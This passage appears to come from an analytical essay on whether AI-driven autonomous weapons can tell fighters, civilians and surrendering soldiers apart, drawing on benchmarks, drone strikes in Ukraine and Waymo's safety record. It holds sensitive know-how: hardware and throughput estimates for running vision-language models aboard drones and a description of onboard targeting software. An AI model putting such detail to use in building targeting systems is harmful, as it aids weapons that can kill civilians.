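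A model can also know about a custom and fail to recognise it. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported that models scored about 8 to 28 points lower on factual questions about cultural objects when they worked from a picture instead of text. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models tested, had the largest drop. A written exam on local customs could therefore make a weapon's model look much more competent than it would be over a real village.

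### Reading a surrender

Misreading a sign most clearly leads to an unlawful killing when the sign is one of surrender. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that recognising surrender is much harder than recognising an enemy soldier. A machine might find soldiers by looking for body-sized heat sources close to radar reflections typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it also has to detect that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands.

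The signs of surrender also vary between countries and kinds of unit, and the two sides may not share the same conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They intend the enemy to notice, and they intend to make their wish so plain that failing to notice would be unreasonable.

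Soldiers who fake a surrender lack the first of these intentions, and their trick is legally known as perfidy. If a drone treated every pair of raised hands as a surrender, a gun crew could raise theirs whenever it came near and start firing again after it left. If soldiers surrender to a drone that cannot take prisoners and nobody comes to collect them, they may be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then start to see every surrender to a drone as a trick.

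The claim that machines cannot recognise surrender is empirical. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why they couldn't, though in 2015 the problem seemed likely to last, perhaps for several decades. Human soldiers often fail to recognise surrender too, and Sparrow leaves open whether machines should have to do as well as real soldiers, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly.

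Wood replies to arguments of this kind that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The soldier has to make the intention clear, and the other side doesn't have to guess at it. Soldiers can do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, hoisting a white flag or saying that they surrender. Wood adds that the recognised gestures are, or accompany, acts that leave a soldier unable to do harm. In Wood's view, machines can reliably recognise such acts, and some South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already.

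This answers a large part of the objection. If a soldier has thrown away his rifle and walked into the open with empty hands, a weapon can spare him without knowing what he is thinking. But the weapon has to respond correctly to the gesture as well as recognise it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested older models on six hand gestures in eight settings, such as a building site and a hospital ward. A raised palm can be a greeting or an order to stop. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right safety response only 53.3% of the time. Ignoring the picture and always giving the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%. A small panel decided the right answers, which are open to dispute. Even so, a demonstration that a weapon can detect raised hands doesn't show that it will respond correctly.

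A signal is also clear only to someone who shares the convention, and states don't even agree about what a white flag means. To recognize a spoken surrender, a weapon must be able to interpret the language. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) describes an earlier test in 31 languages in which models did worse in local languages than in English, even on questions about the local culture. The law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an army probably couldn't excuse itself by saying that its weapon could recognize only one gesture.

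### How far could agreed signals help?

Agreed surrender signals could help regular armies a great deal. Sparrow describes some that already exist. A tank crew turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and gets out on top of the tank or beside it. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Two states at war could agree on a short list of signals for infantry, teach it to their soldiers and test every weapon on it. They could also set the weapons to hold fire at anything resembling a listed signal. This would make the weapons easier to fool, but that would matter less if soldiers were close enough to take prisoners.

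Sparrow also considers electronic surrender beacons. Vehicles and ships could carry them, but militias would struggle to give one to every fighter. Beacons would make it unnecessary to recognise other signals only if anyone without an active beacon remained a target, which would be disastrous for a soldier who had lost one. An agreed list of gestures has a similar but milder weakness. A recruit who has never seen the list may surrender the way people do at home, and a man with a broken arm may be unable to make the right gesture.

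Civilians have no agreed signal to identify themselves, and the presumption of civilian status means they shouldn't need one. A family driving to a funeral may not know a drone is watching. If an army announced that it would spare only people who waved a white cloth, it would reverse the presumption and endanger everyone who hadn't heard the announcement.

Wood's rule, under which a weapon holds fire on people without uniforms until they commit a hostile act, avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on why a herdsman carries a rifle. But local knowledge can still matter in deciding what counts as hostile. If wedding guests fire rifles into the air, a drone above them could easily classify this as an attack on itself. Agreed signals therefore solve much of the problem of surrender between regular armies but do very little to help recognise civilians.

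### The soldier who is also a stranger

Heller would compare the machine with the soldiers an army would otherwise send, and soldiers abroad often don't know the local signs either. A twenty-year-old on a first tour may never have seen a funeral in that country. A model trained on descriptions of funerals almost everywhere may well be more accurate on the facts about them. GPT-4o answered roughly half of the African questions in CulturalVQA correctly, although the question writers had tried to make them hard for outsiders. Many foreign soldiers would probably have done worse.

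But that is a guess, because Singh and colleagues compared models with local people, who could also search the web, and not with newcomers. A soldier can also ask an interpreter, and after a few months in one valley may know customs that no one has written down. The tests mostly treat each country as one culture, so they would miss differences between valleys.

A fair test would use recordings from several regions of real encounters with known outcomes. Many would come in pairs, such as a wedding party and an ambush that both involve men firing rifles. Local people, newly arrived soldiers, soldiers near the end of their tour and the model would all judge the same footage. For each group and the model, testers would count harmless people marked as threats separately from missed threats. They would also have to avoid hints such as "Could this be a wedding?", because models often fail to use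 facts they can state when asked.

If the model did better than the new arrivals but worse than the local people, it would meet Heller's standard for that task in places where the army could send only newcomers. If a local interpreter could watch the same footage, the army would still have a better way to avoid killing wedding guests.

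## What can run aboard a weapon

A drone needs a radio link to send live footage to an interpreter or a large AI model. The models with the best scores on most of the tests described so far, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, run in data centres. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon can use only its onboard computer.

### Memory, bandwidth and power

A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have to fit in the computer's memory. Engineers often store each parameter in 16 bits but can round it to 4 bits, which is half a byte. A model of 8 billion parameters then takes up 4 GB. Developers rarely disclose the size of their leading models, but if one has a trillion parameters, it needs about 500 GB at 4 bits each.

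Speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for each token it produces, so

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / size of the model in memory.

With a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s, the 4 GB model produces at most about 25 tokens a second. Generating 250 tokens of reasoning, a short paragraph, therefore takes at least about 10 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres a second to cover 200 metres. Engineers can exceed this limit somewhat by having a smaller model predict several tokens ahead for the main model to check all at once.

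The model also has to process the picture before it can produce its first word. It handles the picture's tokens together, so the limit is how fast the computer can do arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, so a frame of 2,000 tokens needs about 32 trillion operations, which take about one second on a computer that performs 30 trillion a second. The 11,700 tokens calculated earlier for a frame with very small targets would take about six seconds.

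Power is the remaining limit. If a quadcopter uses 200 watts to stay in the air, a 25-watt computer would shorten its flight by about a ninth. A server with eight data-centre chips can draw 10 kilowatts, and no small drone could power or cool it.

These figures closely match Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer module for robots and drones with 8 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 102 GB/s and a maximum power of about 25 watts. The 4 GB model fits, but it has to share the memory with the operating system, the camera software and its own working data. The newer Jetson Thor has 128 GB and 273 GB/s, enough for up to 68 tokens a second from the same model. Nvidia reports 52 tokens a second for the Mistral 3 family of open models on the Thor, with a single user. At that speed the module can read only about 5 GB per token, so the figure must be for one of the family's smaller models. The Thor can also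 use 130 watts, which would cut the quadcopter's flight time by about 40% before counting the extra weight.

### Getting more out of a small computer

Quantization means rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the model four times smaller and up to four times faster. Going to 2 bits would halve the size again, but the larger rounding errors make the answers worse. An army would need to test the rounded version its weapon carries, because the original may score higher.

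In distillation, engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can learn much of the large one's skill at the kinds of questions covered in training, but it has less capacity for rare facts, such as what a gesture means in one valley.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. This makes it faster, but all the parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

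The table gives the best possible results at 4 bits per parameter and 100 GB/s, supposing that the computer had enough memory.

| Model | Memory needed | Tokens per second | Time for 250 tokens | Distance flown at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 25 | 10 seconds | 200 m |
| 30 billion, 3 billion used per token | 15 GB | 67 | 4 seconds | 75 m |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion used per token | 500 GB | 6 | 40 seconds | 800 m |
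| 1 trillion, all used | 500 GB | 0.2 | 21 minutes | 25 km |

A weapon's model could save time by answering in one word, but reasoning at length made some models, including Claude, reliable on altered questions. A quadcopter could instead hover while its model reasoned, and a fixed-wing drone could circle, though this would make both easier to shoot down.

### OpenAI's cloud-only condition

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War use its models in fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. It argues that running the models only in the cloud enforces this, because powering fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning running the models on computers in the field, such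 as a drone's. OpenAI's national security chief gave the same reason in a post quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. OpenAI's update of 2 March added limits on domestic surveillance and kept the cloud-only condition.

The argument is sound for a drone that has to work under jamming, but it is weaker wherever the link holds. A drone could send a picture to a data centre, where a model would choose a target and send back its position. If no person helped choose the target, the weapon would be autonomous even though the model ran elsewhere. A delay of a second or two would hardly matter if the target were a parked truck.

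OpenAI also relies on software that monitors how the department uses its models, its own security-cleared staff and the contract. The contract is narrower than the company's stated red line because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

A cloud model can also help people write the software that a weapon carries. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), a group of Russian freelancers used Claude's coding tool to develop a swarm of kamikaze drones. Each drone was designed to carry a small language model that would control when it attacked, observed or returned to base. The group also used captured footage from Ukraine to train a classifier that sorted targets into "friendly" and "enemy". One of the target classes was "person", but the classifier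 as described had no category for civilians. Because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, the company was able to detect the work and block the group's accounts, but it could not take back code the group had already saved.

### What autonomous weapons have carried so far

Most AI in the drones over Ukraine uses machine vision to keep the drone locked onto a target that an operator has chosen. It does this for the last part of the flight, when jamming is often worst, and the task is much simpler than reading a scene. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that such narrow tasks suit drones because they need little processing power or memory. In two known cases, people died after drones picked targets themselves.

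The earlier case was a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, which became public only in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, ten quadcopters flew to the front line with no radio link or video feed. "Everything it sees will be killed," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the mode they used. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal describes the mission as a one-off and adds that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

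Nobody has publicly named the software. The order to attack everything in an area requires a program that can find people and vehicles, but not one that can tell who they are. An object detector, which draws boxes around things and labels them, would be enough, and such programs already ran on cheap drone computers in 2024. The people who launched the drones apparently relied on the area containing only enemy soldiers. That may well have been true, but it did not protect soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that without a link, nobody can verify afterwards what the drones detected.

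Much more is known about the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied largely on Ukrainian experts and officials. The drone, a cheap Molniya, flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting. Wreckage from the attacks had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. The data on the computer was unencrypted, so the experts could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code showing which types of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

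They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that it then picked out an object there on its own, probably propane tanks. It never reached the tanks, and The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. The evidence about the code comes from one side in the war, but it consistently describes object recognition with a fixed list of categories, and none of the accounts mentions a language model.

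So neither case tests what a vision-language model would do. At Zaporizhzhia, a better model might have noticed the people near the building. But the drone also failed to fly properly, and people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. Better perception would have corrected that choice only if the software could call off the strike.

### Inside a small targeting system

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes this sort of software in unusual detail. In it, a drone searches for three kinds of military vehicle in the snow at −18°C, using a Jetson Orin Nano and no outside help. Its detector, YOLOv8 Nano, has about 3 million parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter model is about 2,500 times larger. The detector takes about 30 milliseconds to process each frame, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 centimetres.

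The system estimates how far away a vehicle is from how large it looks:

distance = f × H / h,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the vehicle's real height and h is its height in the picture. If f is 1,000 pixels, a three-metre-high radar truck that appears 30 pixels high is 100 metres away. The software gets H from the label, so if it mistook a car half as high for the truck, it would also put the car at twice its true distance. Averaging many frames brought the estimates to within one or two metres in the trial.

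The software then ranks everything it has detected by a weighted score and pursues the target with the highest score. If the target disappears behind trees, the drone flies to where it was last seen and searches again. This is Klincewicz's machine with a short fixed list. It never gets stuck working out the consequences of an attack, because it does not calculate them. That hardly matters on an empty Arctic test range, but a family sheltering beside the radar truck would not affect the score unless an engineer had included people in it.

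Similar computers are spreading quickly. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the Jetson Orin in two other Russian drones and a cruise missile. The same module could run a small vision-language model, though slowly, so Russia might be able to upgrade some of these weapons just by changing their software.

### How long until today's best models fit?

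Small models are still well behind large ones on visual reasoning. On FlowBench, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of the size worked out above, trailed GPT-6 Astra by 47 points on pictures of real tables and by 13 points in simulated rooms. Extra training on simulated rooms put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra there but left it 30 points behind on the real tables. A weapon's small model might match a large one on the kinds of scenes it was trained for but fall far behind on an unfamiliar street.

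Small computers quickly catch up with data centres at any fixed level of ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If today's best models have about a trillion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model would have to match them with 125 times fewer. At that rate, this would take roughly 1.9 years if costs fell only because models were shrinking, since 13 to the power of 1.9 is about 125.

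But part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and from data centres reading a model's parameters once to answer many customers' questions, a saving unavailable to a drone with a single user. If models shrink by a factor of only 3.6 a year (the square root of 13), the wait is nearly four years. That suggests a date between late 2028 and late 2030 for a cheap drone. A vehicle or large aircraft with a Jetson Thor could hold a model of 200 billion parameters, only five times smaller than a trillion, and might reach the same point in eight to fifteen months.

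These dates are for matching a benchmark score, and the FlowBench results suggest that matching the same ability in unfamiliar scenes will take longer. An army would also have to retest the small model on its own sensors, because poor images may lower its accuracy further.

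## Self-driving cars as evidence

Driverless cars already do much of what a weapon's onboard model would have to do. They run their software on onboard computers, use real sensors, and move among people whom a mistake could kill. Waymo operates more than 3,000 of them in American cities. Its crash record could support the view that machines can learn to handle confusing human scenes, though its cars have also driven past stopped school buses, which could give skeptics a reason for doubt.

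### From separate programs to one model

Engineers traditionally built driving software as a chain of programs. One found the lanes, cars and people in the sensor data, another predicted where the cars and people would move, and a third planned a path between them. Each program passed on only the kinds of information its designers had chosen. If the first had a category for pedestrians but none for police officers directing traffic, it would label an officer in the road as a pedestrian, and the planning program would receive no information about the officer's raised arm.

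*EMMA* (2024) describes a Waymo research model that replaces the chain with a single network based on Google's Gemini. It takes camera images and outputs, as text, the car's planned path, the positions of nearby objects and the layout of the road. The model handles driving as a series of questions about pictures, so it can use the knowledge of the world Gemini gained in training. It matched or beat models trained separately for several of these tasks.

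EMMA can also reason in words before it chooses a path, which could help most with rare events. Suppose an officer is waving cars onto the wrong side of the road to get them past a fallen tree. A planner with a firm rule about lanes might wait indefinitely. A model that first writes "the officer is directing traffic around the tree" could then cross the line, but only if its path follows from what it wrote. The experiments with impossible requests described earlier show that this doesn't always happen.

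EMMA was a research project, while the safety record below comes from the cars Waymo has in service, which also use laser scanners and radar. That record is therefore good evidence of what machine learning can do on a street, but only indirect evidence about vision-language models.

### The crash record

The most detailed independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, up to the end of 2024, with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas. Companies must report even tiny scrapes to the government, but people often report nothing. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the description of each incident and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported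 to the police, which came to 64 for Waymo.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
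| Hitting or being hit from the side or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall advantage is very unlikely to be luck, but the last two rows are based on four crashes, too few to support a conclusion. Waymo published more informative figures in September 2026, in its own analysis of 270 million driverless miles in five cities up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. It also reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

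Other drivers seem to cause most of the serious crashes that Waymos still have. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of these crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

The comparison with human drivers has limits, several of which Teoh and colleagues point out. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. About half of the crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though this may only reflect where the cars drove. The human average also includes people who were drunk, distracted or aggressive. A car could beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person, just as a machine could do better than Heller's exhausted recruit and still do worse than a rested one.

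### Passing the school bus

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around one while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation that October. Since Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

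The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo's self-driving cars illegally passing school buses. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the fault was that a car might slow or stop for the bus but then continue. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The district reported five more violations that month.

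A year later the problem still wasn't clearly solved. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet found that the update failed to fix the problem. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

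One incident was partly a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth car. Nobody was hurt.

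The car held back and checked with a person, as a cautious weapon would in a doubtful case. The person was wrong, and so were five drivers who could see the bus. This supports Heller's complaint that critics compare machines with ideal people. But the car already had enough evidence to stop, and it reversed a correct decision because someone far away gave it a wrong answer.

The fault also resembles a mistake that a weapon could make when a soldier surrenders. A stop arm, like raised hands, is a conventional signal with a legal meaning, and the right response to either is to hold back until the situation changes. A drone that held fire when a soldier raised his hands but attacked ten seconds later would have recognised the signal and still killed him unlawfully.

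### Dark traffic lights, roadworks and police

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked some of the junctions. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 correctly that day. But some cars first sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo suspended its service and then changed the software to give cars information about outages so that they would hesitate less.

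Each car's caution was sensible on its own, but the plan failed because the same problem triggered that caution in all the cars at once. A smoke screen could likewise make hundreds of a drone swarm's targets doubtful at the same time, and an officer who had time to check one would be unable to check them all.

California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar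 Prieto, 2026). Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year.

Critics have collected other cases that few human drivers would get wrong. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) mentions cars that drove into floodwater and through a crime scene where police had drawn their guns. It also recounts the accident that ended Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car drove 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped beneath it. Pulling over is usually the safe choice after a crash, but the driver has to know where the injured person is.

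In most of these scenes the car did not cause a collision, so a crash rate would not include them. All of the scenes require the car to interpret what people mean or what has just happened, as well as avoid hitting things.

### How often people help

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars' competence depends on remote staff. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*).

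Waymo described its use of remote assistants in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines. They answer questions from the cars and suggest paths, but never steer. A car can reject their advice, and it usually resolves the problem before anyone replies. If it loses contact, it can continue until it finds a safe place to pull over.

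Having seventy people for more than 3,000 cars is weak evidence that the cars rarely need help. The cars were covering four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an assistant was on duty. Waymo says a typical exchange takes only seconds. If it took 30 seconds, a constantly busy assistant could handle 120 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The staffing figure alone can't rule out that rate, though the true one is presumably far lower, since assistants also do chores such as checking whether a car is clean.

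Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistants are safe enough together. That seems right for driving, but it also means that the safety record reflects the car and its assistants combined, and a drone that has lost its radio link would have to operate without such help.

### Cummings and Waymo

Cummings, who once advised NHTSA on safety, draws on self-driving cars in proposing a ban on generative AI in weapons. In a 2023 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Cummings argued that driverless cars replace human errors in driving with human errors in coding. Cummings also wrote that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgment under uncertainty.

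The school bus case fits this criticism well. Stopping for a bus takes only what Cummings calls rule-based reasoning, which existing automation should do best. Yet one software mistake affected the whole fleet, and Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A driver who misunderstands the school bus law endangers children on one route, while thousands of cars running the same software can repeat an error in several cities at once.

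Waymo's reply rests mainly on the totals. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that the company was proud of its record but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025). The totals are strong evidence against the claim that driverless cars are more dangerous than people overall. They don't resolve Cummings's point about prediction, because a system can be much safer than people on average and still fail in a scene that nobody anticipated.

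Although Waymo's cars had a low crash rate on city streets, California restricted them on freeways, and only there, because of how they behaved at roadworks. Applying regulators' approach to weapons would support Heller's proposal to judge machines separately for each kind of combat. But it would be stricter than his comparison of machines with soldiers, since NHTSA is investigating self-driving cars for passing stopped school buses even though human drivers do this too.

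### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a weapon makes n attacks, each independently having the same probability p of being wrongful. The chance that none of them is wrongful is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a spotless record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Engineers use the rule of three to estimate how many error-free trials would show that an error rate is below a given limit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 is wrongful, an army would need about 3,000 attacks with no wrongful ones. If one were wrongful, the army would need about 4,700 attacks in all.

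American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe. Waymo's cars have driven nearly that far, 270 million miles, but they have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Whether that death should count against Waymo depends on whether we measure involvement or fault.

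The human rate also depends on which roads are counted. The figures from Teoh and colleagues imply about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles for human drivers, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have had an average of 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's first 50 million miles, and would have had none about one time in three. Waymo's clean record up to 2024 was therefore very weak evidence about deaths, although the same miles were strong evidence about injuries, which are much more common.

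Waymo can drive 300 million miles in about 75 weeks at the rate it reported in February. An army could stage 3,000 engagements much sooner, but the rule requires them to be independent and representative of real use. A hundred repetitions of each of 30 staged scenes would test little more than 30 scenes. Results from an empty range in the Arctic would also be almost no evidence of how a weapon would perform in a market.

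### Does the evidence carry over to war?

Driving shows that machines can become good at the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common. No programmer could have listed everything that happens on a street in San Francisco. Waymo's software learned much of it from data, and it kept its advantage over human drivers as the company removed the human supervisors and expanded. A 2017 study of Waymo's early test cars found 64% fewer crashes than human drivers had, close to the 68% that Teoh and colleagues found for its driverless cars. Defenders of Sharkey and Suchman's 50-year forecast have to explain why streets turned out to be so much easier.

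A car rarely needs to know who someone is. It has to avoid the man at the kerb whether he is a farmer, a fighter or a police officer, and if it mistakes him for a cyclist, it will probably still avoid him. An autonomous weapon has to use that category to decide whether to attack him. The crash record is therefore good evidence that machines can detect people and predict their movements, but weak evidence about whether they can tell fighters from civilians. Waymo's cars have had some of their most persistent trouble with school bus stop arms, construction zones and police, where they have to recognise what something means.

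Self-driving cars also operate in an easier setting than autonomous weapons do. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, while shelling can change a street overnight. A car can usually stop in an uncertain situation, but a weapon guarding a clinic may not be able to wait. Cars also face almost no deliberate opposition. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise driverless cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. They were only trying to make a point, whereas an army would search for such tricks systematically.

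Feedback may be the most important difference between driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Driverless cars improve because people find out about their mistakes. In Austin, people outside Waymo documented its cars' violations. Cameras on the buses filmed them, the school district counted them, and two federal agencies investigated. The ten drones that Ukraine tested near Bakhmut sent back no video that anyone could check. Without such video, a report may list the dead as fighters only because the weapon classified them that way.

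Undiscovered mistakes also weaken the statistics. If investigators discover a share s of wrongful attacks, n attacks without a known error show only that p is below about 3 / (sn). An army that discovers one in ten of its wrongful attacks would need 30,000 attacks with no known error, instead of 3,000, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrongful.
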